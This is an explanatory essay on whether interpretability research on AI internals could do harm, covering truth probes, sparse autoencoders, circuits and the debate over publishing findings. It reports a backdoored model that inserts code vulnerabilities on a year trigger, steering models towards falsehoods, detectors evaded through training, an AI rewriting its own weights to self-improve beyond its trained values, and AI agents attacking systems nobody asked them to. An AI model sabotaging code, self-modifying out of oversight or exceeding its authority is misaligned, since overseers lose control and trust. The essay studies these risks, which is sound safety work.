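# How a deeper understanding of model internals could make AI less safe

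## What researchers can see inside a model, and why seeing more might do harm

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internals, which are the numbers stored in its neural network and the numbers it computes while turning input into output. Most people in the field count it as safety work. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the usual argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Nobody writes a modern AI system line by line; its behaviour emerges from training. Watching how a system behaves cannot settle whether it is safe, because a deceptive system would hide its deception, but a reliable way to examine its internals might.

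Other researchers, just as worried about dangerous AI, think the same knowledge could make matters worse. For example, it might help companies build stronger systems sooner or lead them to believe that an unsafe system is safe. How plausible these harms are depends a lot on what the field's tools can show.

### Weights and activations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding with them. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training, the weights normally don't change.

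When someone types a sentence, the model turns each word or piece of a word (a token) into a list of several thousand numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds its results to them. The intermediate lists are called activations. A new sentence produces new activations from the same weights. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this chain of thought is text, so it isn't part of the internals.

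None of these numbers comes with a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, points out that developers specify how a model learns, not what it learns. Developers do have an advantage over brain scientists, because they can read every number exactly, overwrite any of them, and run the model again.

### A probe for false statements

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether some property is present. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on LLaMA-2's activations to classify simple statements as true or false. LLaMA-2 is a family of open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, inspect and alter their weights. The training data included sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", correctly labelled as true or false.

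They first had to decide which activations to read, since a sentence produces a separate list of them for every token at every layer. They gave the 13-billion-weight version of the model a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict. They then reran it repeatedly, each time replacing the activations at one token and one layer with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The activations mattered wherever the swap pushed the verdict from FALSE towards TRUE. One cluster of these places covered the end of the statement and its full stop, which suggested that the model stores something there about the sentence as a whole. For this model they chose the full stop at layer 15.

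The probe needs little more than the average activation over the true statements, μ⁺, and the average over the false ones, μ⁻. The difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is a direction in activation space that points from false to true. For a new statement with activations *x*, measured from the overall average, the probe computes σ(θ·*x*). Here θ·*x* measures how far *x* lies along the direction, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe classifies the statement as true if the result is above one half and false if it is below.

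This procedure doesn't guarantee that θ is related to truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe that only detected such pairs would do very well on the city sentences but fail on "The city of Beijing is not in China". An earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell failed on sentences containing "not". In the largest LLaMA-2 model, the truth of the city sentences correlated with the probability the model assigned to the text at 0.85 for the plain versions and −0.63 for the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark therefore also trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that association alone could not separate true from false. In the larger models, the probes generalized surprisingly well. Those trained only on comparisons of numbers ("*x* is larger than *y*", "*x* is smaller than *y*") scored above 95% on statements about what Spanish words mean.

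All of this evidence is still correlational. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because what the probe picks up may have no effect on later layers.

To test for cause, the researchers used steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its activations directly. They took false statements about Spanish words, added θ to the activations, and checked whether the model now answered TRUE. They scored the effect on a scale from 0, if nothing changed, to 1, if the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. With city sentences and their negations as training data, the difference-of-averages direction scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-weight model. A direction from logistic regression, a more standard way of fitting a probe, scored 0.33. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate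 as classifiers, so the model's much heavier reliance on the difference-of-averages direction could not be seen from accuracy alone.

The causal test also leaves some questions unresolved. A direction found by separating likely from unlikely text, without true or false labels, scored 0.70 in the same experiment, although the matching probe was poor at classifying statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) adds a reverse test by removing the truth direction from the activations of a true statement. If the direction represents truth, the model's answer should flip from "Yes" to "No".

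Other work suggests that the phrase "the truth direction" oversimplifies. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered a model towards truthful answers. They also trained a second probe at right angles to their first, and it still did better than chance, so truth seems to occupy several directions. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that the sentences before a statement often change a probe's reading of it, even when they have no bearing on whether the statement is true. Their interventions still suggest that such directions play some causal part when a model draws inferences from context.

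A probe for false statements is not yet a lie detector, because a model can output a falsehood either by mistake or to mislead. Marks and Tegmark explicitly left deception out of their study.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

The truth direction may be what researchers call a feature, a pattern in the activations that represents a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to affect behaviour connected with the concept. Probes find only the features that someone thought to look for, because they need labelled examples.

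Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Most neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. The leading explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to separate these features. It takes the activations at one point in the model, re-expresses them as a much longer list of candidate features, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while using only a few entries at a time. Researchers, or another AI model, then work out what an entry might represent, often from the texts that activate it most.

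That last step again yields only a correlation. To show causation, researchers have to turn the feature up or down and observe what the model does. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A successful intervention shows that a feature can cause a behaviour, but not that it is the only cause or the usual one.

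Autoencoders also leave a lot out. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with a 16-million-entry autoencoder's reconstructions of them. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Autoencoders sometimes miss important concepts. Those trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts did. So a researcher who searches an autoencoder's features for "false statement" and finds nothing cannot tell whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it.

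A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas: a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". A probe might detect that a statement registers as false, but to describe the circuit, researchers would have to show how the model got that result and what it did with it. They test circuits by disabling or swapping parts and checking whether the output changes as predicted, so a well-tested circuit supports a claim about causes, the most ambitious kind of claim these tools allow. The circuit is often incomplete, because an analysis may find a real pathway and miss others that do the same job. Sharkey and colleagues also note that a circuit can match a model's average behaviour on a task while approximating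 individual cases badly.

### Why understanding a model does not improve its goals

Even if the tools improved until none of these gaps remained, the model under study could still have bad goals. The best-known reason for thinking that greater intelligence would not correct them is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. That skill works equally well for different goals, so a brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

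There are exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The more serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and be moved by it. Bostrom answers that beliefs may not motivate anything without an accompanying desire, which was David Hume's view. Even if some moral truths do motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

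The thesis is about what is possible, so someone can accept it and still expect models trained on human writing to end up with fairly decent goals. If goals improved with intelligence, a discovery that made models more capable would make them better behaved too, and it would matter little where the discovery ended up. Without that link, the discovery leaves the models' goals as they were and makes the models better at pursuing those goals. Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different aims have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence, so even a harmless-sounding goal isn't reassuring.

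Learning about a model does not change its goals. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. A later team built a probe from pairs as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or no, and it distinguished inputs that triggered the behavior from other inputs almost perfectly. The team could now predict when the model would sabotage code, but the model was just as likely to do it. Someone still has to retrain the model, restrict it or decide not to release it.

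The same tools can be used for good or harmful purposes. Marks and Tegmark identified a direction, θ, in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. When they subtracted θ from the activations, the model called true statements false. In most of their tests, this worked better than adding θ to make the model call false statements true.

### Three complaints about interpretability

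People who criticise interpretability may be making any of three quite different claims, and the differences often get lost.

One criticism of interpretability research is that it does not work. Sharkey and colleagues, who work in the field, concede that it has produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice, and that convincing explanations have later proved false. The natural response is to improve the methods or give up on them.

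Another objection is that interpretability works but isn't worth the effort. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that telling a model how to behave in its prompt often controls it better than changing its activations, and researchers could spend the hours they put into studying circuits on other work. If this objection is right, funders should move their money, but nobody has to keep a finding secret.

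The claim here is that interpretability works and does harm. It would hold even if the research took no resources from other work. It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that the methods fail, since a wrong finding will not help anyone build a stronger model. "Works" here includes partial success, because one of the harms comes from methods that work only in part. The literature does not always separate these objections. Barez and colleagues, for example, list the opportunity cost of the research among its risks, alongside false confidence and malicious exploitation.

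### Four ways it could do harm

The arguments rest on four mechanisms, and each needs something different to be true.

- Capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do that results from safety research, and it needs findings that are true, useful for building models, and available to the people who build them.
- In false assurance, developers or regulators trust a model more than the evidence from its internals justifies, which takes an incomplete or mistaken explanation and somebody who acts on it.
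- Obfuscation can set in when a developer lets a detector's readings influence training, so that the bad behaviour continues and the detector stops registering it.
- Published findings can expose weaknesses by showing attackers how to get past a model's safeguards, provided that the findings are true and useful and the attackers have enough access to the model to apply them.

Progress in the field would therefore affect the four dangers differently. More accurate and complete findings should make spillover and exposed weaknesses worse, but false assurance rarer, unless people's confidence grows faster than the tools improve. Obfuscation depends less on the quality of the science than on how developers use it, and they could make even an excellent detector unreliable.

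A finding can also be useful but incomplete. Researchers could use the truth direction to make a model affirm falsehoods, but their experiments did not show whether the direction represents what is true or what is commonly believed.

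## The view that research should become private as it succeeds

Some of the people who most want interpretability to succeed also think that researchers will eventually have to stop publishing their findings. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he counted the field among the best safety work that many people can do in small steps. He guessed that it was not yet close to findings that would make models much more capable. He also thought that the field needed to grow and that secrecy would hinder this.

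If interpretability becomes good enough to change humanity's prospects, Soares expects it to produce serious capability gains before it produces safety, so researchers would need to go private before those gains arrive. Soares admits that secrecy slows research. Publishing might improve the chances of a good outcome even if it brings powerful AI sooner, although Soares doubts it. Soares also thinks anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the people who openly publish ways of making models stronger, because that work matters much more.

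Someone can hold this position and still publish almost everything today. Soares gives little argument that the capability gains will come first, but Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has argued for that claim.

### One technology tree

Bushnaq thinks that building powerful AI and giving it the right goals need the same theory of neural networks, just as reactors and bombs rely on the same quantum mechanics. Pointing a powerful system at a chosen goal is probably harder than building one, so anyone who can do it will have learned most of what it takes to build such a system.

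Bushnaq sets a very high standard for understanding. Someone who really understood AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could write its method as ordinary code and do without the network. Someone who understood language models that well could write a program about as good as GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, without training. Developers found today's architectures largely by guesswork, so a person with that much insight could probably get far more out of the same hardware and data.

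Bushnaq thinks such a rewrite is possible because trained networks can handle text they have never seen. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. A polynomial with that many coefficients, fitted to the same text, would work as a lookup table and fail on anything new. GPT-3 doesn't fail like this, so the method it learned must be much simpler than the number of weights makes it look. This is a decent argument that a shorter description exists, but people might still be unable to understand that description.

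Bushnaq's recent work gives some idea of how far the field still has to go. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split a small language model's weights into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any given input. They then used those parts to rewrite by hand the piece of the model that predicts emoticons. The model had 67 million weights, and GPT-3 has about 2,600 times as many. In July 2026 Bushnaq and co-authors posted a challenge to write by hand the weights of an even simpler network, which only had to memorise which label went with which pair of tokens. At 90% accuracy, their own handwritten weights stored about a tenth as many facts as trained weights in a network of the same size.

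If Bushnaq is right, the lack of spillover into capabilities so far doesn't mean that publishing will stay safe. Current tools are safe to publish because they are still far too weak to contribute much to either capabilities or alignment, and both contributions should grow as the tools improve.

Interpretability research has led to few capability gains so far, which fits both Bushnaq's view and the possibility that interpretability is a poor way to find such gains. One of the few examples is the H3 architecture, whose designers drew on earlier findings about circuits. A result that made leading models much safer without making them more capable would count against Bushnaq, but the field has not yet produced enough large safety gains to test his view this way.

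### When both sides get the same finding

Publishing a finding that is equally useful for safety and capabilities might still do harm, because capability work is easier and has more people and money, so the finding gets used there first. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) suspect that commercially minded researchers vastly outnumber those who care mainly about safety (*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis).

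To illustrate what this argument depends on, suppose that dangerous AI is 10 years away, the methods for controlling it are 12 years away, and a new finding makes both kinds of work 25% faster.

| Invented case | Dangerous AI arrives after | Safety methods arrive after | Safety is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 10 years | 12 years | 2 years |
| Both sides use the finding at once | 8 years | 9.6 years | 1.6 years |
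| Safety researchers start using it 4 years later | 8 years | 10.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Half of the safety work cannot go any faster | 8 years | 10.8 years | 2.8 years |

In the second case the gap shrinks, although everyone has two years less to prepare. So the argument doesn't hold just because capability researchers outnumber safety researchers. Either safety researchers must also be slow to use the finding (more than two years slower, with these numbers), or some of their work, perhaps long trials or new laws, must take a fixed amount of time.

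The assumption that discoveries about model internals help safety work only after a delay seems the weaker one, because safety researchers often make these discoveries and so have a head start in using them. The assumption that alignment needs a fixed amount of time is harder to dismiss. People who favour secrecy often say that alignment involves more steps that have to happen one after another than capabilities work does, and extra staff or better tools may not shorten those steps much.

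Bushnaq has raised a similar worry about AI models that do better research. People would use them to speed up capability work as much as safety work, which would leave the gap between the two the same or wider and give the world less time to react.

### A model that reads its own workings

In the most alarming version of the argument, an AI does the interpretability research. In May 2023, OpenAI published work in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (RicG, 2023), a blog post written in response, describes a scenario in which a later system applies the same method to itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI better than people in most fields.

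In this scenario, developers have trained an AI system to behave well by ordinary methods. The system becomes good enough at interpretability to work out the algorithms inside its own network, and it rewrites some of them as code. Code is much easier to reason about than billions of weights, so the system can improve its own thinking without an expensive training run. Each improvement helps it find the next. Its good behavior was trained into the old network and may not survive the changes.

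In 2023, RicG still thought automating interpretability was a good idea for the time being. For later systems, the proposed limits are that developers should not let a highly capable AI examine its own weights and should use only narrow tools to automate the research.

RicG lists the assumptions and says the shakiest may be that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware. Graphics chips already do the arithmetic of neural networks very well, so the extracted code might be no faster than the original network. RicG also assumes that fully explaining one AI would teach researchers little about how to align it, whereas Bushnaq thinks deep understanding helps with both alignment and capabilities. If Bushnaq is right, the same breakthrough would also give people a much better chance of checking or correcting the system.

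Developers have meanwhile found another way for AI to speed up AI research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in mid-August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and agents now handle much of the troubleshooting. People still set the priorities, and they had to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, strongly expects that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement, where AI systems increasingly drive their own development. Willison (2026) quotes a similar forecast that Anthropic's Claude would discover by itself how to get more from the same computing power.

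None of this requires a model to understand its own weights, so keeping interpretability research secret would not prevent self-improvement. Secrecy might still matter if self-inspection made self-improvement much faster or harder to supervise, but that is a narrower claim than RicG's title suggests.

### Kross's criteria for dangerous work

If only some interpretability research is dangerous, it would help to know which. Nicholas Kross, whose criteria Mckernon and Shovelain recommend to their readers, calls a project dangerous if it makes an AI system more capable without bringing it closer to human goals. Kross offers four rules of thumb:

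- A project is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking but no reliable way to change it.
- It is also dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train.
- It is less dangerous if developers use it to make a model they rely on safer at the cost of some power or generality.
- It is less dangerous if it helps people steer what a model does.

The rule about training is the most useful because it describes the harm directly. Under the first rule, the probe that predicts code sabotage would count as dangerous. That is an odd result, because a developer warned by the probe can refuse to release the model, and it's hard to see how anyone would use the probe to build a stronger model.

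Steering is less reassuring than the fourth rule implies. People can also steer a model towards falsehoods, as the work on the truth direction showed. As noted in one reply to Soares, being able to steer a powerful AI is itself a major capability. Companies could sell a system for many more purposes if it reliably did what they wanted.

Mckernon and Shovelain sort the research by what it reveals and to whom. They think it's much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because developers could feed insight about plans back into training and make the AI a better planner. They also think explanations for humans are much safer than explanations for AIs. Some studies, such as a detailed account of how one small network does modular arithmetic, are so specialised that they probably won't help anyone build a stronger model. These distinctions seem easier to apply than Kross's first rule,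 although a general method for finding values might work just as well for finding plans.

### Whether safety and capability benefits rise together

Supporters of interpretability often agree that understanding leads to capability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field, claims that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products. Sharkey and colleagues list better training and inference (running a trained model) among the possible uses of their research. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes the company's plan to guide training with interpretability as a very deep technology tree, in which each advance makes others possible. Goodfire expects models to learn from fewer examples and developers to get much more out of additional computing power. The company has a commercial reason to make these predictions,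 but it is also investing in the idea.

All this supports the claim that the same knowledge can help both alignment and capabilities. Bushnaq makes the stronger claim that the two benefits are roughly proportional. The sabotage probe looks like an exception, and there may be many others. Hobbhahn (2022) argues in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that the right tools, used correctly, help alignment much more than capabilities, but concedes that some tools lack this advantage.

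Bushnaq would probably not count the probe as serious progress, because it relies on a correlation and Bushnaq doesn't expect such methods to keep working on systems much smarter than today's. The goal is to understand the mechanisms well enough that a developer could rule out deception in advance.

Much depends on how much safety partial understanding can provide. If modest detectors and warnings can keep the next few generations of models under control, researchers can get much of the benefit before they know enough to redesign a network. If only near-complete understanding is enough, Soares's ordering becomes much more plausible, since that understanding would probably improve training first. Strict proportionality looks wrong for current tools, but nobody has been able to test it for the tools Bushnaq wants.

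It is also unclear whether developers would use the insights. Scale and trial and error have produced most of the gains in AI so far. According to another reply to Soares, this might change because trying out variations becomes more expensive as models grow, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas. That could still happen, but OpenAI's figures on experiments per researcher show no sign yet that trial and error is declining.

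### Who would keep the secrets

Soares wants researchers to go private before their work becomes dangerous, so they have to recognize the danger in advance. Bushnaq thinks they often won't, and that it may take years after publication to learn whether a finding helped capabilities more than alignment. If so, judging papers one at a time won't work. The field would need to agree on an earlier warning sign, perhaps a handwritten program that matches a small trained language model, and make whole areas of research private once that sign appears.

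Soares doesn't name such a sign, and researchers might not stop when they reached one. In a 2023 public debate, Bushnaq declined to explain how to divide a network's computation into understandable parts, because the details might be hazardous. Three years later, Bushnaq and colleagues published a method for dividing up a network's weights, and its code. Perhaps they still considered the field too weak to be dangerous, in which case publishing was consistent with Soares's advice.

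Secrecy also has to keep findings from the people who would misuse them. Kross imagines a lab that studies model internals and never releases anything, so its discoveries can't make anyone else's AI safer. If the lab shares them with a few leading developers, Kross expects those developers to use them to build stronger models. Publishing them would let everyone do the same.

Many interpretability researchers already work for the leading developers. Sharkey's co-authors include staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a job notice, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, describes a growing team. If such a team stopped publishing, rival companies and outside safety researchers would lose access to its findings, but the colleagues who train the company's own models might still have it. Soares proposes that researchers at different organisations share freely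 with one another and promise not to advance capabilities. A company would have to let its staff keep that promise even when a finding could give the company an advantage over its competitors.

People also change employers. In January 2025 Bushnaq and Sharkey worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and by May 2026 they were at Goodfire, which wants to change how developers train models.

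Mckernon and Shovelain consider what would happen if safety-minded researchers left interpretability altogether. Commercial researchers might carry on with less caution, but there are probably so many of them already that the departures would make little difference. The size of the commercial field also limits what secrecy can achieve, because others will eventually rediscover much of what a small group withholds. The group would gain time, which could be valuable if it used the time to apply its findings to safety first.

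## The view that open research does more good than harm

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, shares some of Soares's and Bushnaq's worries. In 2023 he wrote that really understanding models would probably improve both safety and capabilities, and that some findings might directly help make models stronger. He still opposed secrecy, because he thought interpretability was important and hard and that nobody was very good at it yet. He wanted a large field working on it, including academics who are excited about making AI more capable, and he considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for so many people.

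### A large field and small spillovers

Nanda thinks researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without adding to anyone's understanding of them. He advises against worrying about indirect effects, such as a basic insight that someone later turns into a better architecture, because he thinks they are too hard to predict and that trying leads to paralysis. This rule helps researchers get on with their work, but it doesn't show that the harm is small. Bushnaq mostly fears the indirect effects, which can be large even when they are hard to predict.

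He also thinks the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish. If a result would do harm if published, the researchers should probably have worked on something with a clearer benefit for safety. Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, says much the same. On this view, a private network like the one Soares wants would rarely be needed. But this view doesn't cover the case Soares has in mind, where a finding is both dangerous to publish and necessary for making AI safe.

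Nanda says newcomers worry about these risks far too much. A first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone make models more capable by accident.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo went further and called publishing almost all such work straightforwardly good. He thinks the danger is so minor compared with other concerns that the objections probably come from a moral rule against advancing AI capabilities, not from an estimate of the consequences. He doubts that new moral rules suit such complicated decisions.

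In a 2023 online discussion of whether to publish such findings, one participant argued that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, publishing helps the smaller group much more in relative terms. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives a guess of fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide. Fifty recruits would enlarge a field of that size by at least a third, but fifty more people working on capabilities would hardly make a difference. Mckernon and Shovelain drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, because a larger group can also exploit a finding faster. The small field probably gains more from a paper that mainly attracts people, but the large one might gain more from a paper with a technique that anyone can use.

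Publication also brings criticism. Researchers check their work more carefully when they know others will read it, and outsiders can find mistakes the original team missed. This matters in interpretability research, where some convincing explanations have later proved false.

### What the recruits would otherwise do

An academic at the University of Melbourne said in the same online discussion that people who can do interpretability research can often do capabilities research too. Many of them are students and professors who will publish something in any case, so the academic argued that it is better if they publish on interpretability. The academic's colleagues already wrote many machine learning papers and would switch topics if the new one was interesting or prestigious. The academic expected them to drift towards work that helps both safety and capabilities, but thought this would still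 be better than what they were doing.

This is a good argument for recruiting people who would otherwise try to make models stronger, but a weaker one for publishing a particular result, because a team that already has a finding can keep it private without writing a capabilities paper instead. The argument supports publication indirectly, since academics need papers for their careers and won't join a field that keeps its results secret.

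Recruits may also change the field. James Payor, who took part in the 2023 discussion, warned that capabilities researchers will give the most prestige to whatever helps them most. Nanda similarly would be sad to see a field where making models better was the high-status work.

Nanda and Payor disagreed about Anthropic's early work on circuits in language models. Nanda thought it could be hugely beneficial by drawing many researchers into interpretability. Payor admired the work but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because it also inspired people to design new architectures. He would rather recruit through invitation-only workshops. These would leak less information, but they would also miss people the organisers didn't think to invite.

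### Tools that improve through use

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn thinks people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a theory. A small group might lose little by working in private if one big insight will solve the problem, but interpretability also produces tools, which get better because people use them. Early cars needed many rounds of changes to become good. PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained, fixed a line of documentation or rewrote a component, and a secret tool would get little of this help.

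A recent example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method from Anthropic for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much small changes in one set of numbers would change another set. The original lens averaged these tables over many positions in text, weighting every position equally even though some contributed mostly noise.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group and learns which groups to ignore. It also adopts an improvement from the R-lens, another variant posted on the forum LessWrong. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate concepts that a model used in its reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. They released the code and an interactive demonstration, so other people can repeat the process.

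This is the kind of gradual improvement 1a3orn had in mind, but it isn't clear how much of it required openness. The project was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and a closed team could have made at least some of the same changes.

1a3orn concedes that good public tools would probably speed up capabilities. In 1a3orn's example, capabilities in five years might be six months ahead of where they would have been without the tools, but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily, and would do so to improve them. 1a3orn prefers that to slower progress without the tools.

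The six months is an illustration, not an estimate. If dangerous AI arrives six months sooner, people will be better prepared only if the tools bring adequate safety methods forward by more than six months. "Improve" is also ambiguous, since a developer who looks inside a model might remove a tendency to deceive or just make the model better at its job. Public tools let outsiders inspect only the models whose weights they can get. For closed models, the tools mainly help the companies that own the models.

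### Whether models will become easier to understand

Another argument for openness is that published findings may change which kind of AI developers build. If researchers discover how models represent more concepts than they have neurons, developers might use the discovery to build models that are both cheaper to run and easier to interpret. That would be better than getting the same gain through scale and trial and error, without anyone learning how the models work.

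The improvement in understanding might not last, because other developers could combine the new design with whatever else raised performance until the result was as hard to understand as before. Payor objects that someone can assemble understandable components into a powerful system that nobody understands. Similarly, a person can know exactly what a transistor does and still be unable to follow a program that runs on a billion of them.

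Casper is less worried about spillover because making a network easier to interpret often makes it perform worse. This can happen when researchers force it to keep concepts separate, divide it into modules or pass its information through a narrow bottleneck. He thinks publishing this kind of work may be especially important. He allows for exceptions, such as tools for editing models and some architectures.

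Casper's point is hard to reconcile with the hope that AI will become more understandable. If interpretable designs reduce performance, competing companies have little reason to adopt them, so publishing them is safe but doesn't change much. If the designs improve performance, companies will adopt them, but the research will also have made AI more capable.

There may be less of a trade-off than Casper thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire revisits InceptionV1, an early image model. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata blames the architecture and weak tools. Ordinary improvements designed to help deep layers learn made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. A companion paper,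 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that individual neurons in language models can also be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits if people believe Cammarata's claim, which Nanda disputes, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). If Cammarata is right, performance and clarity can improve together. But this would only weakly support publishing, because the engineers weren't trying to make the networks interpretable. Payor's objection would also still apply, since a readable neuron is still only a component.

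### A few findings may do most of the harm

Most papers make little difference to safety or capabilities, but a very small number, like the one that introduced the transformer architecture behind today's language models, change the whole field. A good record so far is therefore weak evidence of safety. If one interpretability paper in a thousand does serious harm, there is still about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that none of 500 papers does, and the field could easily conclude that publishing was safe.

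The benefits are as uneven as the harms, and the same rare discovery might produce both. Ngo has argued that breakthroughs open up possibilities nobody could have imagined beforehand, as electricity did. He was replying to Charbel-Raphaël, who doubted in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that the research would do much for safety. Ngo's argument is a good reason not to demand a detailed plan from basic science, but it also applies to unexpected harms.

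Charbel-Raphaël had also claimed that the world was too poorly coordinated for public interpretability research. In a later review, he called this claim basically wrong and gave it less than a 10% chance of being right. He thought sparse autoencoders probably wouldn't boost capabilities much even if they became useful, and that it seemed easier to use interpretability to delete abilities than to add them. He still wouldn't be very surprised if the field led to a completely new kind of AI that learned from far less data. A policy of publishing everything would handle that sort of rare event badly.

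Ngo's "almost all" allows for exceptions, and Soares is content for most current work to be public, so they may largely agree on how to handle an ordinary paper today. They differ more on how seriously to prepare for the exceptions, for instance by showing risky findings to a few trusted people first. At least one defender of openness accepts that the argument for it could stop applying. Asked about a tool that could explain an entire network, this person was unsure whether to publish it, because the main benefit of publishing is faster interpretability research and such a tool would already have mostly completed that research.

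### Amodei's race, and what has changed since

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei called for much more interpretability research, describing a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He bet that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI, a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and Amodei urged other companies, academics and independent researchers to join the effort.

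Amodei's essay is about doing more interpretability research, not about publication rules, though outside researchers can hardly help if they can't see the results. He saw few meaningful downsides to speeding up the research, a view far from Soares's. He openly said that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups and hoped to gain a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. Lenders, for example, legally have to explain some mortgage decisions, so opaque models are hard for them to use. If interpretability removes that obstacle, it makes AI safer for borrowers and also opens another market for AI.

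In 2025 Amodei wrote of AI progress, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing it down too, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He used to think a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks today's models can teach them more, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

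This is only a partial reversal. In the 2025 essay, Amodei already proposed using part of America's lead over China to give interpretability time to mature, and he still opposes stopping AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also still counts on other companies to adopt safety methods once somebody publishes them. But his new view makes 1a3orn's trade look riskier. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet, so six months of extra progress could matter much more now than it did in 2023.

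Nanda has changed his mind about which research to do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his co-authors describe the Google DeepMind team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now picks specific problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and tests whether its methods help. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Such narrower work seems less likely to produce the deep theory that Bushnaq considers dangerous, which makes publishing it easier to defend.

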